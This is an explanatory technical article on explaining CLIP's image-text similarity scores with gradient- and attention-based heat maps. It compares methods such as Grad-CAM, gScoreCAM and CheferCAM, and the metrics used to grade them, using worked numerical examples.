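# Explaining CLIP's image-text similarity with gradients, and changing its attention to get cleaner maps

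## What does CLIP compute when it scores an image against a text, and what can a heat map say about the score?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that takes an image and a text and returns one number for how well they match. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP is best known for classifying images without further training. It scores a photograph against texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text with the highest number gives the label. Other systems build on it for image search, image generation and segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel).

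A heat map is the usual way to try to trace such a score back to parts of the picture. It gives each region a value, shown as a colour over the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) includes one for an image classifier that had reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the heat for "cow" lay on the black sheep. People hope for answers like this, but CLIP's heat maps are harder to trust because different methods disagree about the same image and text, and some put most of the heat on the background. It is hard to judge whether that is a fault of the method or a fact about CLIP without knowing which quantities enter the score.

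### One number from two vectors

An image encoder turns the picture into a vector, a text encoder does the same for the words, and a linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) carries each vector into a space that both share. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector $u$ and the text vector $t$:

$$s = \frac{u \cdot t}{\|u\|\,\|t\|}$$

If the vectors had only two entries, say $u = (3, 4)$ and $t = (1, 0)$, the score would be $3/5 = 0.6$. CLIP's vectors have hundreds of entries, but the score is computed the same way.

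During training, CLIP compares every image in a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs with every text in the batch. Training raises the cosines of the true pairs and lowers the others. A learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, multiplies the cosines before they become probabilities, so small differences in cosine can become large differences in probability. At the cap, cosines of 0.28 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat" give odds of about 55 to 1 in favor of "dog". The training data has no labels marking where the dog is in the picture.

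The text encoder is a Transformer, a type of network built around attention layers. It splits the text into word pieces, runs them through 12 layers and keeps only the vector at the end-of-text marker. Three of the eight CLIP models that OpenAI trained also use a Transformer for the image, and most work on CLIP heat maps concerns these models.

### Patches, attention and the class token

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design of the image encoder. The encoder cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For the CLIP model ViT-B/16, a 224 × 224 image and 16-pixel squares give 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear projection turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token, and the encoder adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also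 includes a class token, which starts as the same learned vector for every image and doesn't correspond to any patch.

All 197 tokens then go through 12 layers. Each layer first applies attention, which computes three projections of every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted sum of values,

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

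where $d$ is the length of the query. The formula for the weights is the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1.

Suppose the class token's query has dot products, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, of 2 with a dog patch's key, 1 with a grass patch's key and 0 with the class token's own key. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is (0.76, 0.33). A patch's key affects only its weight, and what the patch contributes also depends on its value, so a patch can have a large weight and still do little for the score. Softmax also magnifies differences between the products. If they were four times as large (8, 4 and 0), the dog patch would get 98 percent of the weight.

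ViT-B/16 does this twelve times in parallel within each layer. Each of these heads works on its own 64 of the 768 channels and has its own attention weights. The layer concatenates the results and mixes them with one more matrix, the output projection. Then comes a feed-forward network, two small layers with a non-linear function between them, which processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there (a residual connection) instead of replacing it:

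$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{FFN}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

LN is layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector separately. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between tokens, so the class token gets all its information about the image through attention weights and values. Because of the residual connections, its final vector is the sum of its starting vector and what each layer added.

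The other five CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network that slides small filters over the image and returns a grid of feature vectors (7 × 7 for ResNet-50 at the same image size). ResNets normally average this grid. Radford and colleagues replaced the average with attention pooling, a single attention layer whose query comes from the averaged grid and whose output becomes the image vector. SigLIP, a later model of the same family, pools its patch tokens similarly but with a learned query, as *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) describes. So in all of these models, an attention layer is the last step that combines information from different image regions before the score is computed.

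### The patch tokens that never reach the score

After the twelfth layer, CLIP normalizes and projects the class token's vector and discards the 196 patch tokens. The score is the cosine between the projected vector and the text vector.

The patch tokens that enter the last layer affect the score because they supply the keys and values from which the class token draws. The same layer also computes a new vector at every patch position, but the score does not depend on these new vectors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, point out that CLIP's training did not use them either, so it never required the final vector at a patch showing a dog to resemble the text vector for "dog".

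A patch token might still match a relevant text, even though CLIP's training never compared the two. The feed-forward network and the normalization apply the same weights to patch tokens and the class token, and the final projection can map a patch token into the space shared with text. But any match there is a by-product of training and isn't guaranteed to be good. The same is true of grid positions in the ResNet models, because the score depends on the one pooled vector and training never compared a single position with a text.

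### Two kinds of map

One way to make a heat map is to project each final patch token to get $p_i$, then compute the cosine between $p_i$ and the text vector.

$$m_i = \frac{p_i \cdot t}{\|p_i\|\,\|t\|}$$

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, set the 196 values out on their 14 × 14 grid, enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and stretch the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This is a patch-text similarity map. It needs only a forward pass, the ordinary run of the model from input to output. (The stretching hides something. A map for "zebra" on a photograph of a dog will also have a region at 1, however poor the match.)

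An attribution map instead estimates how much each region contributed to the score $s$ that CLIP returned. One way to estimate this is by experiment. Petsiuk and colleagues ran a classifier on randomly masked copies of an image and averaged the masks, weighting each by the score its copy received. Another way is to use gradients, which, as Bousselham and colleagues note, require only one backward pass through the model.

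Researchers disagree about which kind of heat map deserves to be called an explanation of CLIP. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the similarity map CLIP's "most fundamental and direct explainability cue", since it is computed directly from the model's own output features. Zhao and colleagues object that the features in such a map need not play any part in the prediction. They are right about this, at least for the unmodified model. In the equations of the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues, the score is computed from the class token, and the map uses the patch tokens instead. A similarity map is still useful for seeing what CLIP's patch tokens contain, and it may well correlate with what drove the score, but it doesn't measure that directly.

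### What a gradient measures

The gradient of the score with respect to a quantity is the rate at which the score changes when that quantity changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, works backwards from the score to compute this gradient for every pixel or intermediate feature at once.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the standard argument for reading gradients as importance. If a model were linear, $S(I) = w^\top I + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would show directly how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

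$$S(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The pixels with the largest gradients are then the ones that need the least change to move the score the most.

"Close to" carries a lot of weight here, as the two-entry example from above shows. The gradient of the cosine with respect to the image vector is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} = \frac{1}{\|u\|}\left(\frac{t}{\|t\|} - s\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right)$$

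which for $u = (3, 4)$ and $t = (1, 0)$ comes to (0.128, −0.096). More of the first entry raises the score and more of the second lowers it. Raise the first entry from 3 to 3.1 and the gradient predicts a gain of 0.0128; the true gain is 0.0126. Now set the first entry to 0, as if someone had removed it. The gradient predicts a loss of 0.38, but the score falls all the way from 0.6 to 0.

A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which can be quite different from the effect of removing a whole region. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) correctly defines the gradient map in terms of small changes, but then describes a high-gradient pixel as one the network is "looking at". This description is common, but it claims more than the mathematics supports. Most methods for CLIP try to partly account for the effect of removal by multiplying gradients by features, and they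 differ mainly in which features they use.

### How researchers grade a map

A heat map can be judged on faithfulness and on localization. Faithfulness is how well the map's ranking of regions predicts how removing or restoring those regions affects the model. Localization is how well the map matches a human-drawn outline of the object named in the text.

Suppose an image has four patches, where a dog covers A and B, C is grass, and D is sky. A heat map for "dog" gives A 1.0, B 0.3, C 0.6 and D 0.0. The model's probability for "dog" is 0.1 on an empty image. A adds 0.5 to that probability, B adds 0.3, and C and D add nothing.

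The main tests of faithfulness are the deletion and insertion curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. Deletion removes regions in order of their heat, hottest first, and records the model's performance $A^{(n)}$ after each of $N$ steps. Insertion starts from an image without usable content and restores regions in the same order. Zhao and colleagues average each curve and take the difference, which they call insertion minus deletion (IMD):

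$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A^{(n)}_{\text{del}}, \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A^{(n)}_{\text{ins}}, \qquad \text{IMD} = \text{Ins} - \text{Del}$$

If the hottest regions matter, performance drops early in deletion and recovers early in insertion, so a good map has a low deletion value, a high insertion value and a high IMD. In the toy image, the map ranks the regions A, C, B, D. Deletion gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.25. Insertion gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.75, so the IMD is 0.50. A map that ranked B above C would have an IMD of 0.65.

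The results depend on how pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues paint removed pixels a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred image, because sharp-edged pieces on a blank canvas can mislead a classifier (an oval piece may be classified as a balloon). They track the probability of one class. Zhao and colleagues instead track CLIP's accuracy at picking the right name out of 1,000 for 50,000 ImageNet images. They use 100 steps of 0.5 percent of the pixels, so their curves stop at half the image. The eight methods they compare have IMDs from −0.134 to 0.137 on top-1 accuracy when the text is the correct class name. Bousselham and colleagues use a similar test in which they erase up to 90 percent of the pixels, once starting with the hottest and once starting with the coldest.

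For localization, the most common measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). A threshold turns the map into a predicted region $P$, and the overlap with the object's true region $G$ is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

averaged over images or classes. At a threshold of 0.5 the toy map selects A and C, which share one patch with the dog out of three in the union, so IoU is 0.33. At 0.2 it selects A, B and C and IoU rises to 0.67. Papers handle this differently. Bousselham and colleagues fix the threshold at 0.5, while the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues searches for the best threshold for every single image in steps of 0.01, so mIoU values from the two papers are not comparable.

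The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), counts a hit if the map's hottest point lies on the object and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the fraction of hits. Zhao and colleagues also report an "energy" version, which measures the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the object's outline (1.3 out of 1.9, or 68 percent, for the toy map).

Li and colleagues added mean score contrast (mSC) in the same 2022 paper. For one map $M$ the contrast is the average value on the object minus the average value off it,

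$$\text{SC} = \underset{i \in G}{\text{mean}}\; M_i \;-\; \underset{i \notin G}{\text{mean}}\; M_i$$

and mSC averages this over the images of each class and then over classes. It runs from −100 to 100 percent. The toy map scores 0.65 − 0.30, or 35 percent.

They needed the new measure because mIoU can miss a map that is upside down. Reverse the toy map, so that A has 0.0, B 0.7, C 0.4 and D 1.0, and the measures react very differently:

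| Measure | Tests | Toy map | Reversed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Insertion | faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| IMD | faithfulness | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | localization | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU, best threshold | localization | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Pointing game | localization | hit | miss |
| Score contrast | localization | 35% | −35% |

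The reversed map gets 0.50 because the threshold is so low that the whole image counts as dog. Something similar probably happens with real maps. In the 2022 experiments, the similarity maps of five CLIP models had nearly identical mIoU on the ImageNet-S50 dataset, between 27.89 and 28.15 percent. This would be expected if the best threshold usually included the whole image, so that mIoU measured only how much of the image the objects fill. The maps' mSC ranged from −16 to −25 percent, so on average they were hotter on the background than on the object.

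A faithful map can also score poorly on localization. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road under it. A map that correctly highlights the road scores lower when compared with an outline of the car. In the toy image, if the model's "dog" score had come from the grass, the faithful map would have peaked on C and failed the pointing game.

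## What happens when Grad-CAM is applied to CLIP?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for turning gradients into a heat map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed it for convolutional networks, years before CLIP. A layer in such a network returns a stack of grids called channels, and each channel tends to respond to one kind of pattern, such as fur or wheels. Write $A_i^k$ for the value of channel $k$ at position $i$, and $y$ for the class score. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of each channel over all $N$ positions, uses the averages to weight the channels, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

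$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i^k}, \qquad M_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_i^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because positions with negative values probably belong to other objects, and their maps localized objects worse without it. They usually take the features from the last convolutional layer, which has the most information about object categories while still keeping a spatial grid.

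The score $y$ can be any differentiable output, so for CLIP one can replace it with the similarity score $s$. *CLIPCAM* (Hsia, Lin and colleagues, 2022) did this to locate objects and actions named in a text without training a detector, and offered the result as a simple baseline. It is not clear whether the map still means the same thing, because CLIP's final layers differ from those of the classifiers Grad-CAM was originally used on.

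### What the averaging loses

Grad-CAM generalizes an older method, CAM, which only works on networks that average each channel over the image and then take a weighted sum of the averages. For such a network,

$$y = \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i^k \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i^k} = \frac{w_k}{N} \;\text{ at every position } i$$

Averaging the gradients loses nothing here because they are all equal. Before the ReLU, $M_i$ is exactly what position $i$ contributes to the score.

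CLIP's ResNet models use attention pooling instead of average pooling, so their gradients can differ between positions. The features at a position affect both its value and its attention weight, and raising one position's weight lowers the others. The same feature can therefore raise the score at one position and lower it at another.

Suppose an image is split into four patches, each with two channels. Channel 1 has activations (2, 0, 0, 0) and gradients (0.8, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4). Channel 2 has activations (0, 0, 0, 3) and a gradient of 0.1 everywhere. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, which is −0.1 for channel 1 and 0.1 for channel 2. Patch 1 gets −0.1 × 2 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, and patch 4 gets 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the map highlights only patch 4. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives 1.6 for patch 1 and 0.3 for patch 4. Grad-CAM misses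 patch 1 because the negative gradients at the other three patches, where channel 1's activation is zero, make the channel's average gradient negative.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identifies this problem in convolutional classifiers. The paper's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies gradients and activations position by position before summing over channels. In one of its examples, Grad-CAM produced a better-looking map for "potted plant" that highlighted only the plant, but HiResCAM showed that the classifier had also used other parts of the picture.

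HiResCAM's guarantee applies to networks that end in a single fully connected layer, because the products of gradient and activation then add up to the score, apart from a constant. It doesn't apply to CLIP, which has a different ending. There, gradient times activation is only a first-order estimate of how the score would change if a feature were set to zero, and it can be wrong in the same way as the earlier estimate for the two-entry vector.

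### One text, or several competing texts

Selvaraju and colleagues compute Grad-CAM from a classifier's score for one class, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the target can instead be the raw cosine similarity between the image and one text. The map then shows which features raise that similarity. Zhao and colleagues use this target in their Grad-CAM baseline.

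The main alternative comes from CLIP-ES, a system that Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, built to produce segmentation masks from image-level labels. They noticed that Grad-CAM maps for "boat" spread onto the water, and maps for "train" onto the railway. They suspect that CLIP's training is the reason, since one caption can mention several things at once and those things never compete with each other. Their remedy is to score the image against a list of texts and use the softmax probability of the target text:

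$$p_c = \frac{\exp(Y_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(Y_{c'})}$$

Here $Y_c$ is the cosine for text $c$ divided by a temperature, as *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) spells out. Let $\alpha_k^c$ be the ordinary Grad-CAM weight computed from $Y_c$. Applying the chain rule and collecting terms, the new weight is

$$\tilde\alpha_k^c = p_c(1-p_c)\left(\alpha_k^c - \sum_{c' \neq c} \frac{p_{c'}}{1-p_c}\,\alpha_k^{c'}\right)$$

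The factor in front is the same for every channel, so it disappears when the map is rescaled. This leaves the weight for the target text minus an average of the weights for the other texts, with more probable texts counting more. So the map shows which features favor "boat" over the other texts on the list.

Suppose one channel responds to hulls and another to waves. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.4 for "boat", and 0.1 and 0.6 for "water". With the raw target, the map for "boat" highlights both the hull and the sea. With the softmax target, if the two texts are equally probable, the weights for "boat" become 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05, and the negative weight removes the sea from the map.

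Lin and colleagues tested this on the training images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a segmentation dataset with 20 object classes. Raw scores gave an mIoU of 49.4 percent. A softmax over the 20 class names raised it to 53.3, and adding texts for common backgrounds such as water and railways raised it to 58.6. With the backgrounds included, the result rose from 43.8 to 57.5 for trains and by 22.8 points for boats.

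The gain in localization is substantial, but the map now depends on texts other than the one it is meant to explain. Adding "water" to the list changes the map for "boat", even though the cosine between the image and "boat" stays the same. The temperature also affects how much each rival text counts, whereas with a raw target it only rescales the map. If "boat", "water" and "dog" have cosines of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.20, and these are multiplied by 100 before the softmax, "water" makes up 99.8 percent of the rival average.

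The competition also causes trouble when an image contains several of the listed objects, because a dominant object lowers the probabilities of the others. Lin and colleagues measured this as "sharpness", the variance of the probabilities of the objects present, relative to their mean. Among 20 prompt templates, those with higher sharpness tended to give worse masks, and the researchers chose "a clean origami {}", which had the lowest sharpness.

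The right target for Grad-CAM depends on how CLIP is used. If CLIP ranks photographs for a search query, the target should be the cosine similarity, but if it picks one label out of many, the other labels' scores also affect the decision. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *gScoreCAM*, use a well-known failure where this distinction matters. CLIP gives a photograph of an apple 85.6 percent for "Granny Smith", but with a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, it gives 99.7 percent for "iPod". They made a separate map for each text and found that CLIP could tell the apple from the label. They conclude that CLIP misclassified the image only because it had to choose a single label for an image with several objects. The separate maps support the claim that CLIP distinguishes the two, but explaining why "iPod" won by so much would require a map of the difference between the two scores.

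### Which features to use in each encoder

In a CLIP ResNet the choice is simple, because every position in the last convolutional layer's grid can receive a gradient, but the results are still poor. Chen and colleagues studied 4,000 samples from RN50x16, a larger CLIP ResNet with 3,072 channels on a 12 × 12 grid. About 47 percent of the Grad-CAM weights were negative, and the average map was negative everywhere before the ReLU. Since this layer's activations are never negative, a negative weight can only lower the map's values. This probably explains why, according to the appendix for *gScoreCAM*, Grad-CAM maps always cover little of the image.

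Chen and colleagues also checked whether Grad-CAM's weights favored channels that overlap the object. They computed each channel's overlap with the object, averaged it over thresholds, and then took a weighted mean over channels. The result was 0.0380 with equal weights and only 0.0390 with Grad-CAM's weights, even after they discarded the negative ones.

The Transformer models have no feature maps of this kind, so Grad-CAM needs the patch tokens arranged on their grid, with each of a token's 768 entries treated as a channel. The final output can't be used because the score doesn't depend on the final patch tokens, so their gradients are exactly zero. Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues therefore use the output of the second-to-last layer, and Lin and colleagues use the features just before the last self-attention.

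Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places inside a Transformer layer from which one could take the features:

- the normalized input
- the attention weights
- the output of each attention head
- the normalized input to the feed-forward network
- the output of the feed-forward network
- the output of the whole layer

In CLIP's last layer, only the first two of these have a gradient that relates to the patches. Wall and colleagues reviewed 175 papers that use Grad-CAM or closely related methods on vision Transformers and found that most do not fully explain how they adapted it, so two maps labelled "Grad-CAM" may come from different calculations.

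Even with a sensible layer, Grad-CAM's formula suits patch tokens less well than positions in a ResNet grid. After eleven rounds of attention, a token carries information from other patches as well as its own, so heat at its position may not reflect what that patch shows. A token's entries can also be negative, and a negative entry times a negative weight gives positive heat, so a patch can light up because it lacks a feature that lowers the score.

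Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with the raw cosine as the target. The hottest point lay on the object in only 18 percent of images. On faithfulness, Grad-CAM had an IMD of −0.074, well below the best method's 0.137. A random ranking would probably get a negative IMD too, because the curves stop at half the image, so deletion always leaves more of the picture visible than insertion does.

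### Replacing the gradient weights with masking

ScoreCAM, another method for convolutional networks, keeps the weighted sum of channels but gets the weights by experiment. It enlarges each channel to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it so that only the regions where the channel is active stay visible, and runs the model on the result. A channel that uncovers the dog should get a high score for "dog". With $x$ for the image, $f$ for the model's score and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the map is

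$$M = \sum_k \beta_k A^k, \qquad \beta = \text{softmax}_k\big(f(x \odot A^k_{\text{enlarged}})\big)$$

The weights are always positive, and they reflect large changes to the image instead of infinitesimal ones. Computing them takes one run of CLIP per channel, or 3,073 runs for each map on RN50x16.

gScoreCAM, the method Chen and colleagues propose, uses gradients only to decide which channels are worth testing. It ranks the 3,072 channels by their average gradient (the same number that Grad-CAM uses as a weight), keeps the top 300 and applies ScoreCAM to those. This takes 301 forward passes and one backward pass. Chen and colleagues describe the method as 8 to 10 times faster. The tenfold figure comes from counting passes, and the times they measured, 7.40 seconds against 55.75, give a factor of 7.5. Grad-CAM needs 0.21 seconds.

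Three tests use the maps as object detectors. The test on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with many objects, turns each map into black and white, draws a box around the largest region and counts a hit if the box's overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. The PartImageNet test does the same for parts of objects, such as a bird's wing. The test on ImageNet-v2, where most images show one central object, averages the results over three overlap thresholds.

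| Method, on RN50x16 | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.90 | 11.59 | 10.91 |
| ScoreCAM | 57.78 | 20.43 | 15.76 |
| gScoreCAM | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 |
| gScoreCAM with 300 random channels | 55.12 | 18.55 | – |

The scores in the ImageNet-v2 column are easy to overrate, because a fixed blob in the middle of the picture reaches 52.5 percent, according to a figure Chen and colleagues cite. Grad-CAM does worse than the blob. On COCO, masking nearly doubles Grad-CAM's accuracy.

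The last row suggests that the gradients contribute little to the improvement, most of which seems to come from running CLIP on masked images. Picking 300 channels at random instead of by gradient lowers the score by only 1.5 points on ImageNet-v2 and 2.3 on COCO, and would save just as much time. This fits the finding that Grad-CAM's weights are barely better than equal weights at favoring channels that respond to the object. Ranking channels by gradient does appear to help with clutter, as gScoreCAM does better than ScoreCAM on small objects and in scenes with many kinds of object, though ScoreCAM does better on large objects.

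### Why the encoder changes the result

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared these methods on both kinds of encoder. Their results on ImageNet-S50 are below, in percent. A negative mSC means the maps are hotter off the object than on it.

| Method | ResNet-50 mIoU | ResNet-50 mSC | ViT-B/16 mIoU | ViT-B/16 mSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-text similarity map | 28.18 | −26.50 | 27.87 | −18.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.39 | 1.30 | 28.59 | −11.05 |
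| gScoreCAM | 62.21 | 33.80 | 24.75 | 7.47 |

On the ResNet, Grad-CAM is a modest improvement on the similarity map and gScoreCAM a very large one. On the Transformer, Grad-CAM is still hotter on the background than on the object. gScoreCAM's mIoU there falls below even that of the similarity map, although its positive mSC means that its maps do favor the object. (If marking the whole image scores about 28, as the similarity maps suggest, 24.75 is worse than no map at all.)

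The collapse of gScoreCAM probably has to do with its masks. A ResNet channel is zero wherever its pattern is absent, so multiplying the image by it can isolate one part of the picture. A channel of patch tokens is positive or negative at nearly every patch, so using it as a mask doesn't isolate anything. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy on COCO, from 20.83 with RN50x16 to 12.73 with ViT-B/32 (their appendix has 10.10 for what looks like the same test), and they acknowledge that the method doesn't generalize well to Transformers.

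Transformers don't always produce worse Grad-CAM maps than ResNets. Lin and colleagues found the opposite order on PASCAL VOC, with 43.8 percent for ViT-B/16 and 38.2 percent for ResNet-50, whose maps concentrated on the most distinctive parts of objects. These numbers aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who used a different target, different prompts and a different image size. But the reversal means that the effect of the encoder depends heavily on how one applies Grad-CAM.

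Lin and colleagues further raised the Transformer's result from 43.8 to 58.6, the figure given earlier for the softmax with background texts, by computing the score from the average of the final patch tokens instead of the class token. They reason that some patches contribute more than others to the class token, while an average treats every patch equally. A more mechanical explanation involves the residual connections. A patch in the second-last layer can affect the class token's final value only through the last layer's attention, but it also contributes to the average directly through its own residual connection, with the same share as every other patch. This is close to the average pooling for which CAM was designed, where averaging the gradients does no harm.

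However, the average of the patch tokens is not CLIP's image vector, so the map that reached 58.6 percent mIoU explains a score that the unmodified model does not return. This was not a problem for Lin and colleagues, because they wanted segmentation masks. They then used CLIP's attention weights to spread the map's values to related patches, which raised mIoU to 70.8 percent. A standard post-processing step that sharpened the outlines raised it to 75.0 percent.

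## How do methods built on attention maps and their gradients explain CLIP?

Lin and colleagues used CLIP's attention weights to spread a Grad-CAM map to related patches, but the weights can also serve as a map on their own. In the last layer, every head has a row of weights that determines how much the class token takes from each patch. Raw attention, the simplest method of this kind, averages that row over the $H$ heads. With index 0 for the class token, patch $j$ gets

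$$M_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(h)}_{0j}$$

This formula doesn't use the text. CLIP's image encoder computes its attention weights without any input from the text encoder, so a photograph has the same raw attention map for "dog" as for "cat".

Raw attention also ignores the first eleven layers, in which patches have already exchanged information. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows these indirect routes by multiplying the layers' attention maps. Apart from a rescaling, it computes

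$$R = (I + \bar A_L)\cdots(I + \bar A_2)(I + \bar A_1)$$

where $\bar A_l$ is the attention map of layer $l$ averaged over heads and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. The class token's row of $R$ is the heat map. It still contains only attention weights, so it doesn't depend on the text either.

In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) object that attention weights leave out the values, and that rollout doesn't distinguish patches that raise the score from patches that lower it.

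Maps made without the text can still look convincing. Bousselham and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlines of the labelled object, using a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP (an open-source reproduction of CLIP). Raw attention, which doesn't use the text, reached an mIoU of 43.83 percent, close to the 44.50 percent of Grad-CAM, which does. If a photograph has one main object, the class token probably draws heavily on that object whatever the text is.

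### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Chefer and colleagues bring the text in through the gradient. Later papers call their method CheferCAM, GAME or HilaCAM. For CLIP's image encoder it works as follows:

1. Run CLIP on the image and the text to get the similarity score $s$.
2. Backpropagate from $s$ to every attention weight. The gradient for $a_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score would rise if token $i$ took slightly more from token $j$.
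3. In each layer, multiply every weight by its own gradient, set negative products to zero and average over heads:

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A^{(h)} \odot A^{(h)}\right)^+$$

4. Start with $R = I$ and go through the layers from first to last, each time replacing $R$ with $R + \bar A R$.
5. Take the class token's row of $R$, drop the class token's own entry and arrange the rest on the patch grid.

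The gradient in step 2 depends on token $j$'s value vector, a dependence that Grad-ECLIP later makes explicit. The gradient also differs between heads. Chefer and colleagues argue that a plain average over heads distorts the map because some heads matter much more than others.

As an example of step 4, suppose there are two layers and two patches, A and B. In the first layer, the only nonzero entry of $\bar A$ is 0.2, from B to A. In the second layer, the class token's row has 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. A's relevance is then 0.3. B gets 0.1 directly and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 through A, for a total of 0.16.

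Under this rule, rescaling the score changes the relative heat of A and B. One can backpropagate either from the plain cosine or from the scaled one that goes into CLIP's softmax. If the example used the scaled score, with a factor of 100, switching to the plain cosine divides every gradient by 100. A then gets 0.003 and B gets 0.001006. The route through A now adds almost nothing to B's heat, which falls from about half of A's to a third. Chefer and colleagues noticed that multiplying by gradients tends to shrink the attention part relative to the identity matrix. They correct for this in their rules for attention between image and text, but not in the self-attention rule, which is the only one CLIP needs.

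The same procedure explains the words when it is run through the text encoder's layers, starting from the gradient of the same score. It uses the row of the end-of-text marker instead of the class token's row. Towhee (2022), a software library with an adapted version of the original code, then divides the words' values by their sum, so the displayed shares always add up to 1, even when the caption fits the image badly.

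AttentionCAM also uses attention maps and their gradients, but it averages the gradients as Grad-CAM does. It weights each last-layer head's attention map by the average gradient over that map, then sums the weighted maps. Two patches therefore get the same head weight even if attention to one raises the score and attention to the other lowers it. CheferCAM avoids this by multiplying each attention value by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does for convolutional features.

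### What Chefer and colleagues tested

Their paper mentions CLIP only in the introduction. Its experiments cover two models that answer questions about images (VisualBERT and LXMERT), the object detector DETR, and a vision Transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. The released code added CLIP. The project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, links to a CLIP notebook, but its instructions for reproducing results cover only VisualBERT, LXMERT and DETR. Paul Hilders, Danilo de Goede and Piyush Bagad at the University of Amsterdam later built a public CLIP demo, and a copy on Hugging Face has a warning that such methods can only estimate what the model does.

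The paper's clearest gains don't carry over to CLIP, because they came from models with attention between two sets of tokens, such as words and image regions. CLIP has no such attention and only compares its two encoders' outputs by cosine similarity. For a model with self-attention alone, the new method mainly differs from the same researchers' earlier one, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), by leaving out layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a set of rules for passing a score back through every part of the network. The two methods performed almost equally well on the ImageNet classifier. When the least relevant pixels were erased first, average accuracy was 55.67 percent with the new method and 55.04 with the old one, where higher is better. When the most relevant were erased first, it was 16.72 and 16.04, where lower is better. These results are good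 evidence that LRP is unnecessary, but because they come from a classifier, they aren't evidence that the maps explain CLIP.

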